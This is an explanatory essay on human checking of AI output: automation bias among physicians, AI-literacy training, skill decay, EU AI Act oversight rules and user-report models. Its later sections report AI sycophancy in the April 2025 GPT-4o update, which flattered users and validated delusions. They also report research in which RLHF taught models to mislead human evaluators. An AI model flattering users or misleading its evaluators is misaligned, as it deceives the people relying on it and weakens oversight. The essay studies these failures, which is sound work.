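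Adding a second person did not help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss events that the automation had not announced. Perhaps each relied on the other to look. People whose training warned them about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. An instruction gives a trained person something to question, but when the automation misses a problem, the person has to be looking at the gauges already to notice it.

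## Teaching people to check AI

A course on AI could have mixed effects, like the warnings flight crews received about automation bias. It might help people reject wrong answers, make them reject right ones too, or give them more confidence in a tool they already trusted too much. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to assign the course at random and then test people on a mixture of right and wrong answers, and few have done both.

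### Trained physicians in Pakistan

Three trials from Lahore tested physicians who already had AI training. In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose up to six written cases. The researchers randomly chose which physicians could use a chatbot as well as the usual reference sources. Experts scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

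The second trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For a randomly chosen half, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

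| Trial | Groups compared | Average scores | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (58 finished) | Chatbot / no chatbot | 71.4% / 42.6% | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Second (44) | Sound advice / advice with errors in three cases | 84.9% / 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |

In the first trial, physicians with the chatbot did much better than the others and took about as long per case. But the chatbot alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points (5.5 to 17.5), so they didn't use all the help it could give. They may have asked it poor questions or rejected good suggestions, and the scores can't show which.

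In the second trial, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Physicians whose advice contained errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the 14-point gap in the main score came entirely from the other three cases, where it averaged about 28 points.

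Not all of that loss is automation bias, because the comparison group had sound advice rather than no advice. Suppose a physician would score 70 on a case alone and 90 with sound advice. If the advice is wrong on three of six cases, a physician who spots all three errors and works those cases unaided averages 80. A colleague with sound advice on all six averages 90, so the first physician scores ten points lower without being misled by any error. A third group without a chatbot would have shown whether wrong advice pushed physicians below their unaided level.

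Neither trial tested the training, because all the participants had received it. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, a public listing of the second trial, gives at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice as a condition of entry. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points to the same errors, which would mean the training helped a great deal, or the same 14, which would mean it did nothing. The second trial therefore shows that trained physicians still make mistakes when their AI does, but not that training fails. For the same reason, the first trial cannot support its researchers' conclusion that AI education is critical to working well with a chatbot. To test the training, researchers could put a random half of a course's applicants on a waiting list, train the rest, and then give both groups the same mixture of sound and flawed AI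 advice.

The third trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, began in January 2026 and tested two aids for trained physicians. One rated the chatbot's general accuracy, and the other used colours to show how much to trust its advice on each case. Among 72 physicians, those who saw both aids did 7.6 percentage points better. This is about half the drop that flawed advice caused in the second trial, but the third used a newer model, so we can't conclude that the aids undid half the harm. We also don't know which aid worked, because the same physicians saw both.

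Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by it more than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so students' sense of being influenced didn't show whether the chatbot had helped them. As in the Lahore trials, everyone received the training, so we can't tell whether more than 26 would have become less accurate without it.

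### A short lesson before the wrong answers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Both gave a short introduction to ChatGPT, but one also explained how it predicts words, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The students given that text spent an average of 3.4 minutes longer reading.

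The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer and reasoning that ChatGPT had produced. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and students decided whether to use each one. The last column shows sensitivity, calculated from the group averages with the formula introduced earlier.

| Text | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.7 |
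| Introduction and AI literacy lesson | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.4 |

Students who had read the lesson followed wrong answers slightly less often, but the difference was not significant. With so few students, the lesson's true effect on this over-reliance could be anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. Students who had read the lesson also rejected right answers almost twice as often. That difference was significant, though its interval is also wide (about 2 to 33 points). The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of the AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

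A general aversion to ChatGPT remains a good explanation for the result. Puppart and Aru doubt this because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall a little, and the data are compatible with a fall as large as the rise in wrongful rejection.

Thinking for longer didn't clearly help students tell right answers from wrong ones either. Students who spent more time on the answers tended to reject more of them, both when the answers were wrong (a correlation of −0.41 between time and acceptance) and when they were right (0.35 between time and rejection).

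Students who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one among the four other options. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong answers and then chose correctly 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Many evidently sensed that something was wrong, or just preferred to try the puzzle themselves, but could not solve it.

The experiment was harsh on students who rejected a right answer. Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options so that students couldn't reject it automatically and then pick it anyway. Students who rejected a correct answer because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves then had no way to give the correct answer, and Puppart and Aru counted them as having wrongly rejected ChatGPT's.

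Some earlier lessons worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and wrongful rejection. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who in 2021 reduced over-reliance with a short warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. People were told when to be suspicious, not only that AI can be wrong.

Instruction can also make people worse at a task. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who had received an overview of prompting did worse than those who used GPT-4 without one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares experiments on reliance, classes the overview as training in prompt engineering. Such training teaches people to get more out of an AI, and may have encouraged the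 consultants to use it on a problem they would have solved better by trusting their own judgment. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a course on a newer model can have the same fault if it teaches people how to use the tool and not when to avoid it.

### Practice, role play and known weaknesses

A two-hour workshop at a French middle school gave pupils more practice. They worked in small groups, each with a goal and a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* compares 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not:

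| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who took the workshop became more careful with incomplete prompts without becoming much more dismissive of complete ones, but this result could easily be chance. Their sensitivity to the difference between the two kinds of prompt was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, which was not a significant difference. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The largest change was that they asked follow-up questions twice as often after a poor start. The workshop may have done more to make pupils act on their doubts than to make those doubts more accurate.

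This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. Class timetables determined who attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in science ability or motivation. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the researchers didn't test whether they could.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to complete an interactive tutorial or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. People taking the tutorial played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the responses that earned the highest reward. Afterwards, a chatbot tried to persuade each participant to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause or choose a featured hotel.

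The tutorial reduced the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). But success rates fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial may have made people harder to persuade in general. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no cause, which seems to show discernment. However, the tutorial also affected who paid at all, so these averages compare different kinds of people.

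Fan and colleagues also accounted for participants' education, which made no detectable difference to whether the chatbot persuaded them. Each step up their education scale multiplied the odds by 1.02, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.25. Few studies look at schooling and AI training together, as this one does, but resisting a sales pitch is different from noticing a wrong answer.

A more direct approach is to teach people where a particular AI fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 people said whether they would use an AI to answer each of a set of test questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 SD). People without graduate training in computer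 science improved more than those with it.

The lesson also misled people on some subjects. Their accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions of the AI's weaknesses to questions that those descriptions didn't fit. The study had no comparison group. Its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so a more typical group might have found the lesson harder to use.

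Even someone who knew which kinds of question an AI often gets wrong would miss most of its errors if they were scattered across many other kinds. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem on which a model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned to distrust GPT-4o on that type of problem would get no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors, and might reject up to two right answers for every wrong one. As models improve, such lessons probably become less useful and go out of date faster.

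People who can predict an AI's errors also don't necessarily get better results. An earlier lesson of this kind, by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), did not make people more accurate when they answered similar questions with a chatbot's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that people may know an AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question themselves, much like the Estonian students. Training people to check AI cannot give them the domain expertise that would help them answer such questions.

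Some recommendations for training go beyond the evidence behind them. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 university students spend three days studying how language models work, some with ChatGPT and some with conventional resources. Before the experiment, the students rated their own skill at prompting an AI and checking its output. Among those with ChatGPT, these ratings predicted who gained most, while university grades and prior knowledge did not. However, students who felt confident with AI may have differed from the others in other ways. Anand and Idan advise firms to provide short courses in this skill, but they did not randomly assign students to such a course. They randomised other kinds of help, including a map of the topics to study, which made results more even.

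### How checking skill fades

Most of these researchers tested people within minutes or days of the lesson. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model what happens over longer periods. If K is an organisation's skill at finding a particular kind of error, then

K next period = q × K now + u

Here q is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next, and u is the skill that new practice and training add. If 90% survives each period and a single course raises skill to 1, skill falls to 0.35 after ten periods without practice. To stay at 1, people need enough practice to add 0.1 each period. Gan and Gan chose the 90% figure only for illustration, and real rates of loss will vary with the task.

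Training also takes time to work. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1 whenever its automated checking system breaks down, its skill falls by 10% each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it starts at 1, its skill drops to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the training helps. It would have to start at about 1.37 to avoid falling below 1.

An organisation might let skill lapse without being careless. In the model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the organisation pays for practice only while the drop in errors is worth the cost. Human skill adds less when the automated checker is better, so the organisation maintains less of it. The table gives simulated results for three checkers after a long spell without a breakdown.

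| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches nearly every error until the checker fails, then misses almost four in five. These results depend on Gan and Gan's assumptions about costs and rates of loss, but the direction of the effect is plausible wherever human skill and an automated checker can substitute for each other. But where an expert has to interpret a tool's findings, a better tool may make skill more valuable.

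The best evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Gan and Gan describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several hospitals that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, the detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Doctors need to be able to find adenomas unaided to notice the ones an AI has missed.

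Budzyń and colleagues observed the change without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so it may have had other causes. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, for instance if doctors used AI for patients at higher risk. Doctors may also have put less effort into unaided procedures without losing any ability. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then have all of them examine the same recordings unaided.

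Some professions already require people to keep practising. Under American rules, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in a type of aircraft within the past 90 days to fly passengers in it. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and must take an operating test every year. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This suggests that a qualification earned years ago, whether a degree or an AI certificate, may be a poor guide to how well someone can check AI outputs today.

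An organisation can measure checking skill by planting known errors among correct cases, as in the bonus scheme of Yin and colleagues, but it needs many of them. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases measures sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.25. The Estonian students had eight puzzles each, far too few to follow one person's skill over time. Some expectations of human checkers are also demanding. Catching 90% of errors while rejecting only 5% of right answers takes a sensitivity of 2.9 by the same formula, whereas the best group in Shaw and Nave's experiments reached 1.2.

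### Warnings, clues and what appears on the screen

The more successful lessons gave people a clue that distinguishes good output from bad. The French pupils learned to check whether a prompt contained what the task needed, and Stringham and colleagues' participants learned which subjects to distrust. The Estonian students read mainly that ChatGPT makes mistakes, a warning that applies equally to every answer and so gives no reason to reject one rather than another. In signal detection terms, a general warning changes how readily people reject answers, while a good clue can improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good answers from bad.

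The French workshop was also much longer than the Estonian lesson and included practice, and either difference could explain its better results. Length alone is evidently not enough, because the Lahore physicians had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Practice with feedback looks more promising. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback and a bonus were much better than the others at telling right answers from wrong ones, though no one had taught them about AI. None of these researchers randomly assigned participants to a long course with practice on real errors and then counted both the wrong answers participants accepted and the right ones they rejected.

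Changing what users see has had mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether they were right or wrong. A chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so having an explanation doesn't help users tell which is which. Sources, by contrast, increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

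Citations were less helpful to the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). When physicians had first answered wrongly, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% if it didn't. But when they had first answered correctly, they resisted wrong advice 35% of the time if it had a citation and 92% if it didn't. The two studies may not conflict. A source helps a reader who opens it and finds that it doesn't support the answer, but a citation that seems to support a wrong answer makes the answer harder to dismiss. Advice with citations may also have differed in other ways, such as how plausible it sounded.

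More detailed displays can also raise agreement with an AI without improving judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. People with the plainest display rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice and 32.2% of its right advice. With the richest display, they rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the right advice. Sensitivity, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was between 0.3 and 0.4 with both displays, so the richer display mainly made people more likely to agree with the AI.

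The colours in the third Lahore trial varied from case to case, so they could show physicians which advice to doubt. Users don't have to remember a lesson for such a signal to work. But the signal is only as good as the system's estimates of where it is likely to be wrong. If a wrong recommendation appears in a reassuring colour, a physician who has come to rely on the colours has less reason to examine it than one who has never seen them. Physicians still need their unaided skill to catch that error, and that skill fades without practice.

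<!-- Note for the editor: the third Lahore trial's result (72 physicians, 7.6 points) comes from the brief. The registry page gives the design and a planned enrolment of 50, but no results or interval. The 2023 consultant study was not among the pages either; its result rests on the brief and on general knowledge of the study. -->

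## Oversight spread across ordinary users

A hospital or an airline can choose the people who check an automated system, train them and test whether their skills have faded. Nobody selects, trains or tests the people who use a chatbot at home, but their ratings and complaints still influence how it behaves. European law has many rules for oversight by chosen and trained staff and very few for oversight by ordinary users.

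### Appointed overseers in European law

The EU's AI Act gives oversight duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to the providers that develop them and the deployers that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring separate checks makes sense, since crews of two in the flight simulations did no better than individuals.

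According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", suspend a system that may present a risk, and report serious incidents. The article doesn't specify how to establish competence. An employer might look for a degree, experience in recruitment or an AI course, although evidence from doctors and teachers suggests these are not interchangeable.

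Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It left both articles unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

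Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and it covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. It used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July, they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU made the change because it considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on small firms. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *AI literacy* that the law requires no standard course or certificate. It still recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care if someone is harmed. An employer can therefore comply by running a course, without checking whether staff catch more errors afterwards.

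Private users are outside this system because the legal definition of a deployer, which the Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A tenants' union that uses a chatbot to advise its members is a deployer and must support its staff's AI literacy. A tenant who asks the same chatbot the same question at home has no duty to check the answer, and Article 4 doesn't oblige the chatbot's provider to teach them how. The tenant can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office can now investigate such complaints about the systems it supervises. But a wrong answer about a notice period is unlikely to be a breach.

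Appointed overseers also face difficulties. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on questions that developers of recruitment software should answer to comply with the Act. They point out that a company building on another firm's AI model may not get enough information about that model, which makes it harder for employers to oversee the finished tool.

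Overseers can also run out of time. Naito states the condition for genuine review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review, L the time each one takes and C the reviewers' total time. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity stays fixed, doubling that capacity once delays the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito has patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind, and has not tested the condition against data. Ordinary users seem to offer a way around it, because every chatbot answer already has a reader. The number of potential checkers grows with the number of answers.

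### A thousand readers of the same mistake

Suppose a user notices an error with a probability of 5% and, having noticed it, reports it with a probability of 10%. The chance that any one user reports it is then 0.5%. If n users see the same error and act independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The middle column of the table shows the results. The last column shows what happens if the average chance of noticing an error is still 5%, but half of all errors are invisible to everyone and users have a 10% chance of noticing each of the others.

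| Users who see the error | Chance of a report if all errors are equally noticeable | Chance of a report if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 50.0% |

Having many users can make up for inattention, but not for knowledge they all lack. If an AI wrongly says that a landlord needs a statutory declaration to evict someone, and none of the tenants who ask know otherwise, ten thousand of them are no more likely to report the error than ten. Having many users also does little to catch an error that only one person sees, such as a misreading of a clause in that person's own lease.

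Even when reporting works, it comes too late for many people. In the middle column, the first report arrives after an average of 200 users have seen the error, about 190 of whom did not notice it. The report protects later users if the developer acts on it.

The developer also has to distinguish valid reports from mistaken ones. If a chatbot gives a million answers and 1% are wrong, users who report 0.5% of the wrong answers will produce 50 valid reports. If they also report 0.1% of the right answers, they will produce 990 mistaken reports, so fewer than one report in 20 will be valid. Grouping reports about the same answer helps. Suppose each of these answers goes to 1,000 people, and the developer investigates only those that attract at least four reports. It will find about 74% of the wrong answers, and about 28% of the answers it investigates will be wrong. However, chatbots word their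 answers differently each time, so someone has to recognise that four reports concern the same mistake.

### When users vote

Developers also collect ratings, which work more like votes. If 101 people independently judge an answer, and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The majority is right about 98% of the time when p is 60%, but only about 2% of the time when p is 40%. Voting magnifies whatever tendency people already have, so it helps only on questions that most of them get right.

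An average accuracy above 50% does not guarantee that the majority of a large group of raters will be right about nearly every answer. For example, if raters are right 80% of the time about two thirds of answers and 20% of the time about the rest, their average accuracy is 60%. The majority will be right about nearly all of the first group and wrong about nearly all of the second, so its overall accuracy will be about 67%, and adding more raters will not improve it.

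Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest how such a vote might go on problems with a tempting wrong answer. Their best group, which received a bonus and feedback, rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw. If 101 people voted independently at that rate, the majority would reject only about 6% of the wrong answers. This is a pessimistic case because most questions people ask chatbots are less deceptive, but users most need protection from errors that look right.

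### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in AI as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery or excessive agreement. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

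According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers during training, several "reward signals" score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and changes to the model's memory and training data may have contributed.

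Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no measurement to support their unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison considered letting automated tests and user trials overrule these experts to be the company's biggest mistake (Willison, 2025).

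Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found one version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. That version had done best in user trials because people returned to it more often. If this is right, the company overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

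The testers, who were experienced model designers, probably noticed more because they could compare the model with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their advantage was expertise in this particular job. A user in the trial saw only answers to their own questions. It is pleasant to be told that a business idea is brilliant, and a user may need many conversations to realise that the model gives every idea the same praise.

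OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked people who had spoken up but did not say how much their complaints had contributed to the reversal compared with its own monitoring.

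The flattery was unusually easy for users to catch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a great many people encountered it within days and could compare examples in public. They also needed no specialist knowledge to recognise it. Far fewer people would see a false rule about notice periods, and most of them would have no reason to doubt it.

Users' ratings therefore helped cause the problem, and their complaints helped expose it. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, so a model trained to earn more of them will also learn to make mistakes that people like. A complaint can instead prompt someone to check whether the answer was wrong before changing the model. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it may make sense for developers to use the two ratings differently.

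OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give expert testers more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to base training more on users' long-term satisfaction. Training on long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people tire of, but satisfaction won't reveal errors they never discover. Volunteers may also be keener on AI, and more experienced with it, than most people who will use the update.

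### Why approval drifts away from accuracy

Even a weak preference for agreement among raters can make a model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

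For example, suppose a user states something false and the model writes ten possible replies. Three agree with the user, and two of those score well. Seven correct the user, and three of those score well. Agreement makes up 30% of all the replies but 40% of the high-scoring ones. If training makes the model imitate its high-scoring replies, and the same scoring pattern holds in each round, the share that agree will rise from 30% to 40%, then to 51% and 62%, even though most of the high-scoring replies in the first round corrected the user.

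Replacing human raters with automated ones is not a simple solution, because reward models can have a strong bias of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions, adding a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. When a model had preferred the right answer without that sentence, it switched to the user's wrong one in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. The researchers tried to remove the bias by editing the models' internal representations. This reduced one model's switching rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but raised a different model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on another set.

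Users may also reward a friendly manner without realising that it can reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief. Someone who sees only the warmer answer can immediately judge its tone but may have no way to judge its accuracy.

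Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained on human feedback, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The model had not improved at either task. People with more time might have caught more of these errors, but ordinary users are often in a hurry too.

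Even when a chatbot disagrees with a user, the disagreement may be unclear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes how models surround a correction with agreeable phrases and hedges. In a study with 300 online workers, participants sometimes thought replies that pushed back on a false premise were neutral or even supportive. A thumbs-up on such a reply doesn't show whether the user accepted the correction or missed it.

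The people a sycophantic model harms most may be the least likely to report it. *Position* (2026) discusses reports of people whose chatbots kept affirming beliefs increasingly detached from reality instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. Someone in this state may take the chatbot's support as evidence that they are right, and would presumably rate its responses highly. Relatives who read the conversations afterwards recognised the problem, which a system that relies only on the user's feedback would have missed.

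### Faults that users found first

Users sometimes notice harms that experts have missed. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied several cases in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, including Twitter's automatic cropping of photographs. In 2020, users suspected that the software favoured white faces over black ones, and tested this by posting photographs with the faces in different positions. Twitter had looked for racial bias before introducing the software and found none. Its researchers later confirmed that the software slightly favoured white people and women, and the company largely stopped cropping photographs automatically.

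Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) organised this kind of work more deliberately in *End-User Audits*. They gave 17 people without technical backgrounds a tool for examining software that rates how toxic online comments are. The participants found problems that experts had already identified, as well as less familiar ones. For example, the software underrated the toxicity of veiled hate and overrated that of slurs that minority groups had reclaimed.

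These people contributed something that more schooling would not necessarily provide. Someone in the group that a slur targets may know at once whether a comment using it is hateful or friendly. This knowledge is a form of domain expertise, and it is widely spread across the population. OpenAI also learned from real use how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its testing.

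Such successes don't show how reliable the method is, because we hear only about the faults that users found. In Twitter's case, anyone could see the result and repeat the test in public, but chatbot users see private answers and may not know that others received the same ones. Lam and colleagues also gave their participants a purpose-built tool, rather than relying on them to click a button.

### Whose errors get corrected

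An education gap in noticing errors would grow if there were also a gap in reporting them. In this invented example, two groups ask a chatbot about different subjects, and 500 people in each see an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing the error | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of reporting it once noticed | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that any one user reports it | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Average number of reports from 500 users | 6 | 0.5 |
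| Chance of at least one report | 99.8% | 39% |

Group A is four times as likely to notice the error and three times as likely to report it after noticing, so it sends 12 times as many reports. A developer that fixes the most reported problems first will improve the chatbot for group A and may conclude that group B has few complaints.

The gap matters much less when both groups ask about the same things. Once someone in group A has reported an error and the developer has corrected it, group B benefits too, much as Indian farmers benefited from their educated neighbours' experience with new seeds. People are most exposed to uncorrected errors when their questions differ from everyone else's, for instance because they claim a particular benefit or live under unusual local rules. People who use a less common language may also be exposed. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites two studies suggesting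 that models are more sycophantic in languages other than English.

The evidence that schooling itself protects people against wrong answers is limited, so group A may not consist of graduates. Whether people report the errors they notice may depend on other things, such as their confidence in dealing with companies or their belief that somebody will read the complaint. A developer could test this by asking a sample of users about their schooling, showing them known errors, and recording separately who notices the errors and who reports them.

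Voting can also magnify a small gap in accuracy between groups. If graduates judged a certain kind of answer correctly 60% of the time and non-graduates 45% of the time, a majority of 101 graduates would be right about 98% of the time, and a majority of 101 non-graduates about 16%. Developers would do better to weight raters by how well they judge answers already known to be right or wrong on the same subject than to count only graduates' votes. Non-graduates could be the better judges of another kind of answer, and excluding them would remove the people who know most about problems that graduates seldom have.

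### Which errors need a specialist

Whether ordinary users can be relied on depends mainly on whether they can notice the error and how many of them see it.

| | Many people see the same error | Few people see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Users can notice it** | Flattery, or an emergency number for the wrong country. User reports should reveal it. | A wrong figure copied from the user's own document. The user has to correct it, and a report helps few others. |
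| **Noticing it takes expertise** | A false rule of tenancy law. Specialists should check samples of answers on the subject. | A misjudged combination of rare symptoms. Neither reports nor samples will find it quickly, so the chatbot should ask more questions or refer the person to a doctor. |

The severity of an error also matters. It may be acceptable for 200 people to see a clumsy recipe before anyone reports it, but not a fatal dose of a medicine. Specialists should look for dangerous errors before release, even if some users could spot them.

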